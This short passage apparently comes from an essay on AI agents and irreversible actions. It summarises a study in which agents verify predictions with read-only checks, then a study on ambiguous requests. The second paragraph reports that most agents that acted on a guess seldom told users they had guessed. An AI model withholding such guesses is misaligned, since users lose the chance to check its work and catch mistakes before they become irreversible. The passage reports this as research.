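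Agents can do better if they look for reasons to stop. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) had an agent predict the effect of each action that would change something, list specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and check them using actions that change nothing. The agent went ahead only if the checks ruled out every possible error it had listed. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a test that simulates everyday apps, its success rate was 14.9 percentage points above the best alternative when the model could reason at length first, and 25.2 points above when it couldn't. This appears to be what Fisher and Hanemann called independent learning, since the agent finds out what it needs to know without making the irreversible change. The method works for facts the agent can look up, such as which booking a request refers to, but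 not for what a user will want next year.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record, when the agents had seen only part of the list. They acted more often when the action was reversible, which is sensible because a reversible mistake destroys less option value. But of the 12 agents that acted in one version of the test, 11 told the user about the guess in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. Users who don't know that an agent has guessed have no reason to check its work, and may not find a mistake until it is too late to undo it.
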